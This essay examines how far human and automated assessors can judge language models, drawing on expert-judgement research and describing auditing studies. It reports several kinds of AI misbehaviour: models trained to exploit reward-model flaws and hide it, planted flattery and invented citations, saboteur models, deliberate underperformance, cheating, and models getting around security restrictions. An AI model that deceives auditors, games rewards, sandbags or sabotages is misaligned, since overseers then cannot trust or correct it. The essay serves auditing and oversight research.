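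People who rely on an assessment mainly need it to be right, and Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* includes superior, reproducible performance in its definition of expertise. Performance is often hard to measure, so many organisations go by reputation. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives the example of firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less if a certain captain had been there. Their opinion is some evidence of the captain's skill because they saw how far the fires spread. Hardly anyone has seen how an assessment of a language model turned out, so a reputation for understanding models is much weaker evidence of expertise.

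### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954, a year before he and Cronbach published their paper on construct validity, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the people were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success, violence and return to crime. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

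Later reviews support a milder version of this result. Kahneman and Klein describe a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and others of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Part of the clinicians' problem is inconsistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from MMPI profiles whether 861 patients, whose diagnoses were already known, were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

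A formula that copies a clinician's usual way of weighing the scales can be more accurate than she is, because it applies the weights the same way every time. Suppose her usual weighting, applied perfectly, would produce judgements that correlate at 0.50 with the true diagnosis. In practice she varies, so two rounds of her judgements on the same cases correlate at only 0.64. Her actual judgements then correlate with the true diagnosis at 0.50 × √0.64, or 0.40, while the formula reaches 0.50.

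Any assessor of a language model has to predict its behavior more accurately than a simple baseline does. If a psychiatrist or an interpretability researcher predicts how often a model will hide its mistakes, that prediction must be more accurate than assuming the model will hide them as often as the previous model did.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied professionals with excellent intuition, expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the professional must have a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

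Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The signs were real, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them. Share prices fail the first condition, because traders would already have acted on any reliable public cue.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he knew how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

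Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he infected the patients because he didn't wash his hands in between. An interviewer who suspects that a chatbot is hiding distress could similarly prompt the reports that seem to confirm the suspicion by asking about it warmly. The chatbots that Khadangi and colleagues tested reported far more anxiety to a warm therapist than to a neutral interviewer.

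Expertise is also usually uneven. A review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and clinical psychologists. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are uneven in this way.

### Do assessors of models get such feedback?

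A language model with fixed weights should be a good subject to learn from, because an assessor can predict how it will answer an insult, send the insult a hundred times, and check the prediction within minutes. However, small changes in wording can reverse a model's answers, and a new release can end a pattern that took months to learn. For example, two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk would drift into spiritual bliss, but an assessor who expected the same of any Claude model from the 4.5 generation onwards would have been wrong.

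The psychiatrist who interviewed Claude Mythos Preview could see at once whether the next reply was the expected one, but not whether the five predictions about conduct came true. The welfare chapters of Anthropic's later system cards don't follow up the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem in psychotherapy with people. Therapists get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous, which leads to overconfidence.

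Psychometricians get a reliability coefficient as soon as they run their software, but it measures only how consistent the answers are. To learn whether a score means anything, they have to compare it with behaviour, and those who have done this with models have mostly found a poor match. The ethologists' simulated island could provide much better feedback. Observers could write down what they expect an agent to do in the next hour, run the simulator, and check the log. Cloos and colleagues described the behaviour after it happened, so their study didn't train anyone to forecast it.

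Interpretability researchers have the quickest feedback on causes. They add a vector, count the blackmail emails, and find out the same day whether the vector had an effect. They learn about the scenarios they built, but less about whether "desperate" is the right name for the vector or how often the state matters in ordinary use.

People who test models for a living read thousands of transcripts, and many must have developed good intuitions about what to look for. But they learn from the problems they find and rarely hear about the ones they miss. To learn what they miss, they need to examine models whose problems someone else already knows.

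### The auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic's March 2025 study "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" was based on this idea. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's replies during post-training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. It had acquired the general aim of doing whatever it believed the graders would score highly, and further training taught it not to reveal that aim.

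The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found its hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into features that people can interpret. They also tried conversational tricks, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to conceal the aim when speaking as the assistant, but it might still reveal it when writing as the user.

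The game had only four teams, and the one that lost also had the least access, so the results can't separate skill from access. The teams also weren't divided by profession. A game between teams of clinicians, psychometricians and ethologists, all with the same access, would show much more about which training helps.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly, described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fix on their first idea, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and data search were essential to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing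 the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a harsher method. The combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

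The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
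| Chat, plus many prepared openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. None requires access to activations.

Knowing how developers train language models helped the agent find one planted behaviour, in which a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it. Clinical interviews and questionnaires have no equivalent of this technique.

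Agents did not always use their tools well. Those that could have the model continue raw text never did so in two thirds of their runs. Others forced the model to begin its reply with words it would probably have produced anyway. Steering models towards honesty led them to report faults they didn't have, which the agents then wasted time investigating.

Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An agent that never contacted the model but always included flattery, deference to users and self-promotion among its guesses would be right about three of the 14 behaviours, or 21 per cent of the models. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the harsher training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. The audits of those models may therefore have achieved little more than a well-informed guess would.

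### Sorting saboteurs from ordinary models

A real audit ends with a decision about whether the model is safe to release, rather than with ten guesses per model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that decision in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester then produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to say which models were saboteurs.

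He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each of the others. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, and someone guessing with the knowledge that there were three saboteurs would do so one time in ten. His stated probabilities and the transcripts of open sabotage are better evidence of success than the number he got right.

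On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three. It had detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. This is a rare case in which human judgement clearly added something to a mechanical rule, though a rule that reported the worst transcripts as well as the average might have caught the other two.

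The experiment had only one human auditor, so it can't show whether his experience mattered. Giving a newcomer the same transcripts for two hours would be a quick way to find out. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because their training didn't teach them to hide. One wrote in its private reasoning that it had a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic".

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

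An assessor who can find planted behaviours may still miss the ones that ordinary training produces, because planted behaviours can leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models, each further trained on one narrow subject, with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training even when the models were reading unrelated text. Ordinary post-training mixes many subjects and aims, so the researchers expect its traces to be much weaker and more spread out.

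Auditors may also depend on models to reveal their dispositions in what they say. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used models with planted biases in medical reasoning. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor found it by conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). A natural disposition may never appear in words, as when the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat while its reasoning stayed calm.

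Audits also differ in their setting. Automated auditors usually invent the situation, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) warns that inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The paper proposes starting from a recording of a real coding session and letting the model continue it. Giving the auditor realistic material doesn't always make its scenarios more realistic. In one comparison in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), AI judges rated an auditor's scenarios at 7.40 for realism when it had a real codebase to draw on, and at 7.82 when it had no material.

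Still, some of the skill at finding planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Anthropic's automated tester, which found seven of ten planted behaviours, also found the spiritual bliss state in Claude Opus 4, which nobody had planted. But Anthropic can't calculate how many natural behaviours the tester missed, because there is no list to compare its findings with.

Failure in these games is therefore more informative than success. An assessor who can't find a strong, simple disposition that someone planted deliberately is unlikely to find a faint one that nobody intended. Finding the planted disposition is easier than assessing a model in practice, so success shows less. *AuditBench* gives some idea of how much easier, since success fell from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

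### What the professions' own rules require

Psychologists already have rules for assessing unfamiliar populations. For American psychologists, these are in the American Psychological Association's (APA) *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Under Standard 9.02, reproduced in *Standard 9* (2014), psychologists use tests whose reliability and validity have been "established for use with members of the population tested". If no one has established them, psychologists must describe the strengths and limitations of their results.

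The rule therefore allows a psychologist to give a language model an anxiety questionnaire, but not to present the score as if it meant what it means in a patient. Reporting that Gemini has "severe anxiety" would break the rule. The psychologist could instead report Gemini's answers and note the lack of evidence about what they measure.

Standard 2.01, in excerpts published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2020), limits psychologists to populations and areas within their competence, which must come from sources such as education, training and supervised experience. In new fields that have no recognised training yet, the standard still requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to ensure their work is competent. Model psychology is such a field. A clinician who learned about context windows, asked an engineer to check the set-up and had a colleague rate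 the transcripts could reasonably claim to have taken such steps.

The code applies only to psychologists, not psychiatrists or engineers, and its drafters were thinking of human beings. It is being revised, and according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, members of the task force were to discuss the current draft at the association's convention in August 2026.

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. The *Standards* require anyone who interprets a score in a way nobody has validated to justify the new interpretation, and to collect new evidence if necessary. The evidence can concern the test's content, how respondents arrive at their answers, the test's internal structure, its relations to other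 measures, and the consequences of using it.

Big Five questionnaires do badly on most of these when given to a language model. A company that used such a questionnaire to approve a model for release would also be responsible for the consequences.

Both sets of rules leave open what "population" means here. A developer could validate a test once if it means all language models, but would need new evidence for each release if it means one version of one model. The sensible answer depends on the test. If a measure has predicted the same behaviour across several generations of models, it is reasonable to expect it to work on the next one, but evidence from a single version supports using the measure only on that version.

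### Who should do the work

Anthropic has assigned much of this work to a "model psych" team within its interpretability group. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), an interview with his father, the team's leader, Jack Lindsey, says it studies higher-order cognition, such as personality traits, emotional reactions and introspection. He places this research on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. The team also helps audit models before release by looking for internal signs of deception or of awareness of being tested, according to MATS's *Jack Lindsey*.

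Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. When his father asked how studying animal brains had qualified him to understand language models, he answered, "I'm not sure it does". He then explained that researchers in both fields study how networks of simple units together produce behaviour, and that he can record every unit in a model as often as he likes. His hesitation is reasonable, because the method he learned during his doctorate transfers to models, but knowing it doesn't guarantee that his judgements about them are right.

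He also mentions needing to understand computer security, which none of the four disciplines teaches. Mythos Preview gets around security restrictions in such sophisticated ways that learning enough to understand what it did is one of the harder parts of his job. Without that knowledge, an assessor can't tell a clever repair from a break-in, or judge whether the model was being reckless.

Others want a separate "LLM psychology" that starts with behaviour, and they compare it to the study of animals. Researchers would first explore widely, as Jane Goodall did with chimpanzees, and then test their ideas by returning to an interesting moment in a conversation, changing one thing and letting the model continue. They also want tests designed for language models, because a questionnaire about beliefs doesn't account for how the question itself shapes a text predictor's answer. Researchers have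 already done some of this, for example on the simulated island. The practical objection to a fully separate field is that behavioural researchers without access to activations may be unable to decide between two explanations that predict the same text. Interpretability researchers have the reverse problem when they lack good behavioural measures.

There is a case for choosing experimental psychologists over therapists, because they are used to coming up with rival explanations and designing controls to rule them out, and they could learn the interpretability they need. Critics reply that being good at imagining human minds may be a handicap in assessing something so unlike a human mind. The evidence on expert judgement favours the researchers, mainly because they run experiments that can prove them wrong, and therapists who ran such experiments would have the same advantage.

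After a year of conversations with Claude, the psychotherapist Robert Saltzman warned that when a model behaves like a coherent and attentive person, "the projection is almost inevitable". By projection he means seeing a mind where there is only fluent language. He was struck when Claude told him that it was self-aware, "Full stop", but he attributes the statement to its training.

His own account shows how hard the warning is to follow. He writes that Claude changed the subject in ways that "felt deliberate", which is the kind of impression he tells others to distrust. It also assumes an answer to whether there is a mind to see. Therapists have some protection because they are trained to notice how a patient makes them feel and to treat that feeling as information about both people. Engineers rarely get such training, and nothing suggests they are immune to projection.

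### Independence and access

Anthropic commissioned the psychiatrist's assessment, supplied the model and published the result itself. It also employs Lindsey's team and employed the auditor who sorted the saboteurs. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and Anthropic has published plenty of unflattering information about its models.

Readers can't see the assessments that a developer leaves unpublished. Suppose a developer commissions three assessments, each with an even chance of reaching a reassuring conclusion. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will be reassuring, and the developer can publish only that one. If developers announced every assessment before it began, readers would know whether any were missing, and the announcements would take almost no effort.

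Professional ethics help only a little. Under the APA's Standard 1.03, also among the SIOP excerpts, psychologists whose employer's demands conflict with the ethics code should explain the conflict, make clear their commitment to the code, and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. This protects a psychologist who has been asked to drop a finding, but not one whose contract never gave her the right to publish.

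Access is a harder problem than payment because it limits what an assessor can find. The team with the least access failed in the 2025 auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game from that year, in which conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Anyone can examine the activations of a model with public weights, as Lindsey points out, but only insiders can examine Claude's. Insiders are therefore better equipped than outsiders, though less independent.

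Developers could give outside researchers more access without handing over the weights. A researcher could send code to the company, which would run it on the model and return the readings. A contract signed before anyone knows the results could guarantee the researcher's right to publish them. The assessor should also see the version that users will get. The psychiatrist who assessed Mythos Preview worked with an early snapshot. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a hacking test, both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published investigations, so readers could compare the developer's account with an outsider's.

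### A test for any assessor

A psychiatrist, an interpretability researcher and a hobbyist could all take the same examination. Running it would require a developer willing to supply models and an outside referee who keeps the answers and measures the outcomes.

Before a model's release, the assessor studies it for a fixed time, say 20 hours, and gives the referee 100 written predictions. Each names a situation, a behaviour and a probability. For example, the assessor might give a 70 per cent chance that, in coding tasks with a broken test, the model will claim success without mentioning the fault in more than 5 per cent of runs. After release, the referee runs the tasks and, where privacy allows, checks records of ordinary use.

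The referee can grade the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. An assessor who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so a useful assessor has to score lower than that. The number of predictions matters too. Getting 60 of 100 even-odds predictions right is only just distinguishable from luck, and less than that if many of them concern the same trait.

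The rule that the new model will do whatever its predecessor did is a better baseline than a coin flip. Kahneman and Klein note that a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that stay the same. The first two are easy to arrange for language models, but each round of post-training may change the conditions. An assessor can improve on the baseline by predicting where the new model will differ from the old one. The referee should also collect forecasts from a newcomer who has had the same 20 hours and from an AI model that has read the same transcripts. If the newcomer does as well as the psychiatrist, the psychiatric training added nothing to the forecasts.

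Blind identification tests whether a written profile describes one model in particular. Most assistants are polite, careful and helpful, so a profile can sound accurate and still fit all of them, as horoscopes do. The assessor writes profiles of eight models, and a second person tries to match them to eight anonymous records of behaviour. Guessing would produce one correct match on average, and four or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The records should contain actions instead of the models' own prose, because someone who knows nothing about a model's character could recognise it by an emoji it often uses. Whoever runs the test could add a few models with planted behaviours and a few harmless ones, to see what the assessor misses and how often the assessor raises a false alarm.

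A second assessor from the same discipline should do all of this separately, starting from new conversations. Low agreement between the two would usually limit how accurate either one's forecasts could be, and it would suggest that the result depends on which psychiatrist or interpretability researcher the developer hired.

The referee should report separate scores for conversation, for long tasks with software tools and for behaviour under pressure, because an assessor may be good at one and bad at another. Assessors should then see how each of their predictions turned out before they start on the next model. Few have had such feedback, and without it another 20 hours of interviews may make them more confident but no more accurate.
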